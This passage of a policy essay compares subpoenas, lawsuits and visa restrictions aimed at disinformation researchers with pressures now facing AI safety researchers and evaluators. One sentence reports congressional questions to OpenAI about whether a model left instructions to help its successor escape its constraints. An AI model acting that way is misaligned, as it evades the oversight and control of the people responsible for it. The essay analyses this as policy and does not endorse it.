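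Researchers were also harassed before the dispute over the partnership. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021) cataloged harassment of academics, including calls from the right and the left to fire them, threats of lawsuits, and the doxxing of their friends and family. Later accounts of abuse therefore can't all be attributed to the House investigation.

The surveys are larger but less direct:

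- *State of Independent Technology Research 2025* draws on surveys, interviews and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries. In CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, a summary by a climate coalition, 85 percent named lack of resources as their biggest challenge and 60 percent said they struggled to get the information they needed. Those are serious problems, but many of them would exist without any subpoenas.
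- Ithaka S+R (2026) surveyed researchers at US academic institutions in the fall of 2025 and received 4,003 responses. Its brief, *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, covers respondents in states with "divisive concepts" laws, which restrict how public institutions teach subjects such as race. Of these, 48 percent said the laws limited their freedom in research and 29 percent said they had personally avoided some research. This is the best evidence that political pressure changes what academics study, but it concerns state laws and all academic fields.
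- Elephant in the Lab's *The global decline of research communications in the disinformation field* counted institutions' social media posts containing words such as "misinformation" and "propaganda" from June 2024 to June 2025. The study left out institutions devoted entirely to disinformation, including the Observatory, because a retreat from the subject would be easier to see at places with broader interests. Posts are a poor substitute for research, however, and interest in the subject would naturally fall after the November election.

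None of these figures isolates the effect of the subpoenas and lawsuits. The evidence of a chilling effect on disinformation researchers still consists mostly of individual reports, and the most detailed ones come from a lawsuit about a later policy.

### The visa policy and the challenge to it

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners he held responsible for censoring Americans. An internal memo extended the restrictions to anyone "complicit in" censorship and to immediate family members. US immigration law lets the secretary exclude or deport noncitizens whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. To exclude or deport someone for speech or association that would be lawful in the United States, he must personally determine that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

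The State Department first used the policy against Brazilian judges. In December 2025 it sent consular officers a cable about applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. The department told the officers to search résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work in fields such as fact-checking, content moderation and trust and safety, and to look for grounds to refuse anyone who had done such work. The press reported on the cable, and the government has acknowledged it but never released it.

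On December 23 Rubio barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under European law
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against hate and disinformation on social media
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse

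Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident, and a court temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026), which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Its complaint includes anonymous accounts, which NPR described in a report carried by the public broadcaster GBH. An adjunct professor who studies online harms to children had left the country. A content moderation expert with permanent residence had switched to more "politically neutral" topics and stopped traveling abroad. A professor who feared losing an H-1B visa had stopped writing op-eds and decided against public events for a new book on disinformation.

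Researchers also gave evidence in signed declarations, some under their own names. Emma Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, said that she censored her own writing and considered the risk of deportation even when invited to speak inside the United States. The coalition's director said that some members refused to put their names to its report or asked to be removed from its website. The coalition suspended its US events and split its annual summit in two so nobody would have to cross a border, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

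The government replied that these fears were subjective and that members had chosen to withdraw. Boasberg thought the second point had "some force, but not enough". He considered the withdrawals a predictable response because the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organizations and Rubio had warned others to "reverse course".

That reasoning was enough for a preliminary ruling, but the testimony can't establish how common such withdrawals are. The coalition and its lawyers selected the accounts to support a lawsuit, and outsiders can't check the anonymous ones. People hurt by the policy are more likely to volunteer than people unaffected by it, though the most frightened may not come forward. The accounts also provide little evidence about the Observatory. The visa policy began almost a year after the Observatory lost staff and directly threatens only noncitizens,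 while many of the people Jordan's committee pursued were Americans.

On July 14, 2026, Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that the coalition would probably succeed in showing that it penalized protected research and advocacy because of their viewpoint. The suspension applies beyond the coalition's members, but he did not rule on any individual visa refusal or deportation, and he declined to issue a separate order against retaliation. On November 4, after the two sides argued over what the suspension covered, the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that it included a disputed paragraph, according to the filings listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The institute, which represents the coalition, still lists the lawsuit as ongoing.

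## How far the warning applies to AI safety research

Few if any writers on AI safety have named the Observatory as a warning to their own field, so the lesson is mostly inferred. DiResta comes closest, though her subject is foreign propaganda about AI, not the testing of AI models. In 2026 X reported finding roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Politicians soon talked as if all 200,000 had stirred up opposition to data centers. X had not revealed how many people the 200 accounts reached, and the Stanford team that used to check such things was gone. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience.

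The two fields overlapped well before that. In January 2023, SIO, OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a study of how language models could make propaganda cheaper to produce and harder to detect. The countermeasures the researchers discussed included cooperation between AI companies and platforms to identify machine-written content. Critics were already calling that kind of cooperation censorship.

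Opponents of AI safety draw the parallel much more readily. A critic wrote in The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* that the word "safety" is "doing the same work here that 'misinformation' did". David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee urged Congress to remember what had become of CISA before creating any AI agencies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on *Public-facing censorship is safety theater* warned that the public confuses their research with censorship by large technology companies.

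### Congress turns to AI

The House subcommittee that had investigated the election partnership turned to AI in February 2024, with a report on National Science Foundation grants. The Washington Times (2024) put the alleged spending on AI censorship tools at nearly $40 million, including $750,000 for a University of Michigan project called WiseDex. According to an account on the House Judiciary Committee's website, grant recipients had emailed one another that the public could not spot falsehoods online, and that veterans and conservatives were worse at it than most people.

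Some AI researchers lost funding over the charge of censorship. In 2025 federal agencies canceled scores of grants on the ground that the research had led to the censorship of conservatives, though there was no evidence that any of the studies had done so, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). One grant was for a tool at the Rochester Institute of Technology to detect photos and videos fabricated with AI. The researchers' projects used AI to study or counter false claims, which is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

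The subcommittee's second AI report, in December 2024, came closer to safety research. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who served on the subcommittee, quotes it in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026). The subcommittee wrote that AI companies had rushed to obey the Biden administration, "even allowing the government to inspect new AI models before they are released". Government evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release, so the subcommittee made a standard safety practice part of its case about censorship.

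The government's AI testing body has survived the accusation of censorship. The Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI but kept the AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group whose *Initiative #7* (2025) lists the order among 57 "censorship initiatives", wrote that the administration had "simply rebranded" the institute.

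On March 13, 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Adobe, about pressure from Biden's officials. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* described these documents as subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee calls them letters, both in its *Letters* and in its announcement, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. A company can decline a letter more easily than a subpoena.

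Jordan asked for five years of communications about restricting what AI models produce or learn from, including companies' discussions with third parties. A company that complied might hand over an outside researcher's emails about a model's harmful answers, even if Jordan had never contacted the researcher.

Jordan's later subpoenas to AI companies concerned foreign regulation. In November 2025 he demanded OpenAI's communications with foreign governments about content moderation, as MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025), he was concerned that rules in places such as the European Union, Britain and Brazil would limit what Americans could say on AI platforms. By March 2026 ten technology companies were under subpoena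 on this subject, including six of the original 16.

The committee's list, which runs to July 2026, includes no demand to an AI safety research group, but it is incomplete because it omits the November subpoena to OpenAI. Nonprofit status does not protect a group either, since Jordan subpoenaed the Southern Poverty Law Center, a nonprofit civil rights organization, in May 2026.

Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act, introduced that June, would let Americans sue federal employees who coerce, or merely encourage, an AI provider to suppress or alter outputs because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, 2026). An official who asked a company to block instructions for making a pathogen would probably be safe, because the request has nothing to do with viewpoint, but one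 who passed on a researcher's complaint about political bias might not be. The researcher would face no liability under the bill, but officials might become reluctant to talk to researchers.

### The free-speech argument

The subcommittee also heard a more careful critique from Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan free-speech group. In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) argued that people gain knowledge through decentralized testing of ideas, including ideas that turn out to be wrong. He said a regulatory panic could let a few Americans decide what speech, ideas and even questions to permit "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment.'" He also feared that regulation would entrench a handful of companies. If their models shared the same biases, the public would have no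 rival models to check a growing body of supposed facts against.

Lukianoff objects to government power and the concentration of AI in a few hands. A researcher who publishes evidence that a model deceives its users is doing the kind of open testing he defends. His objection is stronger once a safety finding becomes a legal requirement, or once every large developer adopts the same refusals. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann of LMU Munich argue in a position paper, described in LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), that the methods used to stop a model from helping to build a bomb can also stop it from answering legitimate questions about history or politics.

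The same principles can protect AI developers from the government. In February 2026 the Department of War ended its contracts with Anthropic and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The label forbids federal contractors to work with Anthropic in any capacity, according to the Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War*. Lukianoff's organization, FIRE, supported Anthropic in court with the *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), and the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

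### Subpoenas from a company

So far the closest parallel to Stanford's legal troubles has come from an AI company. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, and six other nonprofits that had criticized the company. NBC News first reported the seven subpoenas. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, asked for the groups' communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a California bill on AI safety.

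Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the groups' opposition to the company's restructuring had raised questions about their funding and possible coordination. That is a plausible reason for asking Encode about Musk, since Encode had filed a brief supporting his suit, but a weaker reason for asking about a state bill. *The Influence Machine* reports that OpenAI called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and quotes Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin describing "the most stressful period of my professional life". Calvin was only a few years out of law school, according to a news report that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*.

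The episode shows that a company can use discovery to burden even groups it isn't suing, though it isn't direct evidence about research because Encode is an advocacy group. The Observatory's opponents were politicians and activists, while the platforms it studied mostly cooperated with it. AI safety researchers may face hostile politicians and a hostile company at once.

### Where the cases match

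| Feature | SIO's election work | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to companies | Flagged posts to platforms | Ranges from outside testing to work inside the companies |
| Ties to government | Consulted CISA and accepted officials' tips | Some researchers advise or test models for governments |
| Effect on lawful speech | Could lead to labels on, or removal of, particular people's posts | Can lead to models refusing whole classes of request |
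| Records open to subpoena | Tickets and emails | Test results, emails and chats, often held by companies too |
| Host institution | A private university | Mostly companies and nonprofits |
| Funders | Founding grants that were running out | Company budgets and large private donors |
| Party alignment | Republicans led the attacks | Pressure from both parties, for different reasons |

AI safety researchers' biggest advantage is that much of their work doesn't directly affect anyone's speech. The partnership's analysts singled out posts by real people, who could then complain to Congress or sue. Testing whether a model can write malicious software involves no such person. The two kinds of work are more alike when researchers study political bias, persuasion or election misinformation, because companies may respond by changing what models tell people about politics. A model's refusal to answer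 can also affect all its users, while a flag concerned only one post or a group of posts.

Belonging to a host institution has both advantages and risks for a research group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field built a "parallel universe" outside academia, in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work. Groups outside academia have no university administration to let their contracts lapse, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff probably could not spend millions on lawyers, as Stanford could.

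### Evaluators inside the companies

Recent arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI show how these features combine. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

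Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous help with a biology question, and the company makes the model refuse a wider range of questions in response. Some users would lose answers they could lawfully receive. If they sued the evaluator, they would face the problem that defeated Hines, because the company made the decision under its own policy. The case would be harder to dismiss if a federal official had asked the evaluator to press for the broader refusals and the company felt unable to say no. The announced terms don't require evaluators to relay such requests.

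The evaluators' records are more vulnerable than their legal position. Their messages and test results may be stored on the company's systems as well as their own, so a subpoena to either the company or the evaluators could obtain them. A right to redact a published report does not prevent Congress from obtaining the original.

METR's team depends on Anthropic's permission, unlike the bank examiners Anthropic compared it to, who work inside a bank and have legal powers. Stanford could end the Observatory's election work by letting contracts expire, and an AI company could similarly end an evaluator's access. The evaluator could still publish and test public models, but would lose the work that needs inside access.

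### Pressure for more safety

Much of the official pressure on AI companies is now the opposite of Jordan's. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June 2026 that several states had subpoenaed the company. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that House Democrats sent the questions in August, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News in October. The Observatory never had this many officials demanding the kind of information it produced.

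These inquiries should increase demand for safety research, but they also expose it to scrutiny. A company's most candid account of a safety failure is likely to be in its researchers' messages, so its lawyers may now want those researchers to write less.

Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) that Democrats gain control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on January 3, 2027. Jordan will lose his chairmanship. But the law firm Morrison Foerster expects Democrats to investigate companies' dealings with the Trump administration, much as Republicans did with Biden's. The firm's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) also describes a memo in which the Justice Department argues that certain presidential communications with private parties are shielded from Congress. In 2027, a different party could ask for the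 emails of researchers who tested models for the government in 2026. The Observatory's contacts with officials in 2020 also became a scandal only under the next administration.

### What protections would do

Legal defense funds pay for lawyers, and would matter most to nonprofits like Encode. They would have helped the Observatory less, because Stanford was already paying for its defense and the staff still lost their jobs. To prevent that, donors would need to commit to funding a team's salaries for as long as a lawsuit like *Hines* lasts.

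Indemnity, a promise by the host institution to cover legal costs, addresses the fear that kept some academics from publishing finished research. It works only if the host can afford those costs, so a small nonprofit would also need insurance. An evaluator could ask the AI company for indemnity instead, but its legal protection would then depend on the company it was evaluating.

Safe harbors deal with a different threat. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. It also says that some researchers without connections apply for access and hear nothing back, though this evidence comes from informal discussions among colleagues. A promise would bind only the company that made it, so it would not stop a congressional subpoena or an activist's lawsuit. It would stop a demand like the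 one OpenAI sent Encode only if it also covered discovery in other people's lawsuits.

Keeping fewer records could weaken researchers' defense, since the partnership's tickets helped Stanford win in court even though they also gave its critics material. Deleting messages can also invite more scrutiny. After reports that European officials had switched to auto-deleting messages, Jordan reminded the ten companies that their subpoenas covered such messages too, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

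Published rules for contact with government would address the charge that researchers act as go-betweens. Openness alone is not enough, since the partnership had published its methods before critics accused it. A stricter rule would require researchers to log every request from an official, publish the log after a fixed delay, and refuse any request to seek limits on lawful political speech. Under this rule, officials could still ask AI evaluators to test for dangerous abilities such as hacking. To keep the partnership from accepting the State Department's tip about the activists' video calls, the rule would also have had to bar tips about domestic politics, which would have meant turning away some accurate warnings from election officials.
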